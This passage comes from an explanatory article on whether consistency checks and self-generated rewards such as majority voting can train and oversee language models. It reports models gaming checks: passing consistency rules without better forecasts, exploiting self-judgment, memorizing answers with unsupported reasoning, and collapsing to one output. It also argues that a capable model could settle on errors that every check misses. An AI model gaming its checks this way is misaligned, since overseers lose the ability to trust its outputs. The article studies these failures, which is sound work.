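| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. Yuan and colleagues trained their own model partly on the outcomes of past questions, which are labels, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the consistency rules. Without the reasoning, the improvement in squared error shrank to 2.7%.

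An earlier test, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), found that most models already understood nested and mutually exclusive events. But a model that understands how two questions are related may still give inconsistent answers when it receives each question separately.

Conversely, improving a model's forecasts can also make them more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced contradictions, although the training did not target them. However, removing contradictions alone may not improve accuracy.

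### Training a model to pass

When a supervisor uses a check only to evaluate a model, each violation proves that the model made an error. If the model is also trained on that check, passing is weaker evidence that an output is correct, because training favors any output that passes, right or wrong. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency rules without forecasting better, even though consistency and accuracy were correlated in the models they tested.

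Reinforcement learning on checkable outputs has the model write several answers to each problem, rewards those that pass the check, and makes similar answers more likely. It works best where checking is much easier than answering. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 can form 1,920 expressions with three arithmetic operations and parentheses. Finding one that equals 24 is difficult, but it is easy to confirm that 8/(3 − 8/3) does.

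He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained small models on arithmetic puzzles, with each model judging its own solutions. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model started to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. For a version already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. This is encouraging, though arithmetic is unusually easy to check.

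A model can also pass a check by memorizing answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained models on just eight math problems with known answers. A Llama model came close to its maximum reward in 55 steps, while a Qwen model specialized in math took 302. By then, Llama had gained 10.8 points on a separate math test and Qwen had gained 29.7. Llama's written reasoning often did not support its correct answers, a problem that checking only the final answer can't detect.

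### Rewarding agreement

If no program can check the answers, researchers can reward a model for giving consistent answers. In *majority-vote training*, the model answers each question many times, and the most common answer serves as the label.

He and colleagues show what this does to a single question. If the majority answer has probability p, a full update with reward strength 1/β changes it to

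p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If a wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.40, the right one starts with 0.35, and e^(1/β) is 3, then three full updates raise the wrong answer to 0.95 and lower the right one to 0.03. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that this reward moves a model toward whichever answer already has the highest probability.

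The results can still be very good at first. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a math model's most common answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. In He and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote training initially matched training on correct answers. Then agreement among the model's answers kept rising while accuracy fell, much as likelihood had kept rising while Merialdo's taggers got worse. The most stable settings He and colleagues tried only delayed the collapse to about step 1,000.

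Other rewards based on a model's confidence failed in different ways, depending on what was easiest to produce.

| What training rewarded | What the model learned to produce |
|---|---|
| High probability for the whole answer | Very short answers, since each extra word lowers the probability |
| Low uncertainty about each word | Repetitive text |
| Agreement with the most common answer | The same answer more often, right or wrong |

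Starting ability mattered a great deal in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, where majority voting helped only the models specialized in mathematics. Majority voting rewards a model for agreeing with itself, which it can do by answering "0" to every question. On science questions, a general Qwen model improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged toward a single output.

### Why wrong votes sometimes help

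He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and it still got better at other problems. Wilson and colleagues explain that this can happen because each training step combines the updates from many questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the wrong answers push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel.

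With B questions in a step, unrelated errors grow in proportion to √B and the useful signal in proportion to B. Increasing B from 100 to 10,000 therefore makes the errors ten times smaller relative to the signal. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still favored the right answer on 82% of them.

Errors that share a cause don't cancel out. Reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of training intact, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it. Dong and colleagues found the same difference between random errors and the systematic errors from seed words. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, and even in their own experiments, training on correct answers ended with better results than training on majority votes.

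Supervisors most need help with hard questions, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case on competition mathematics, where almost all the majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, agreement approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

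Researchers have tried filtering out uncertain votes and stepping in when the correct answer starts to disappear. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these measures reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers and gives no independent guarantee that they are correct.

### Can constraints oversee a stronger model?

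The case for using constraints starts with the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. He et al. point out that a proof checker does not become less reliable as proofs become more sophisticated. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence for this, since people confirmed it within a day, while mathematicians had failed to prove the result since 1859.

Several weak checks can also be strong in combination. If each check independently misses half of all wrong answers, ten checks together miss only 1 in 1,024. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would struggle to satisfy many different rules without a consistent picture of the world.

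The opposing argument is that a capable model can search through far more answers than its supervisor can. Suppose only one candidate answer in a million is right. The ten checks would then let through about 977 wrong answers for every right one, and a model trained to pass could settle on any of them. Thirty independent checks would let through only about 0.001 wrong answers for every right one. But real checks often miss the same errors, just as two voting rules that used the same tumor measurement could both be wrong. A model that finds such an error passes every check that misses it.

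Supervisors can also use AI to search for contradictions, as Fluri and colleagues did with chess ratings. The researchers doubt that this will always be enough, because the remaining errors may become too rare to find efficiently. They add that finding no contradictions does not mean there are no errors.

Predictions of long-run effects are even harder to verify. Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 consistency checks for forecasts about events up to 2028. Anyone can run the checks now, but the forecasts' accuracy won't be known until then, and people making a decision with effects over fifty years can't wait to see its outcome. People may also act on a forecast and change what happens, so several different forecasts could each come true if people believed them.

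Some questions may have no adequate check. If a judge denies bail, nobody can observe whether the suspect would have committed another crime, and people disagree about what a fair decision would be even when they agree on the facts. Checking that a worse criminal record never helps a suspect reveals some bad decisions, but a model that denies bail to everyone would pass this check.
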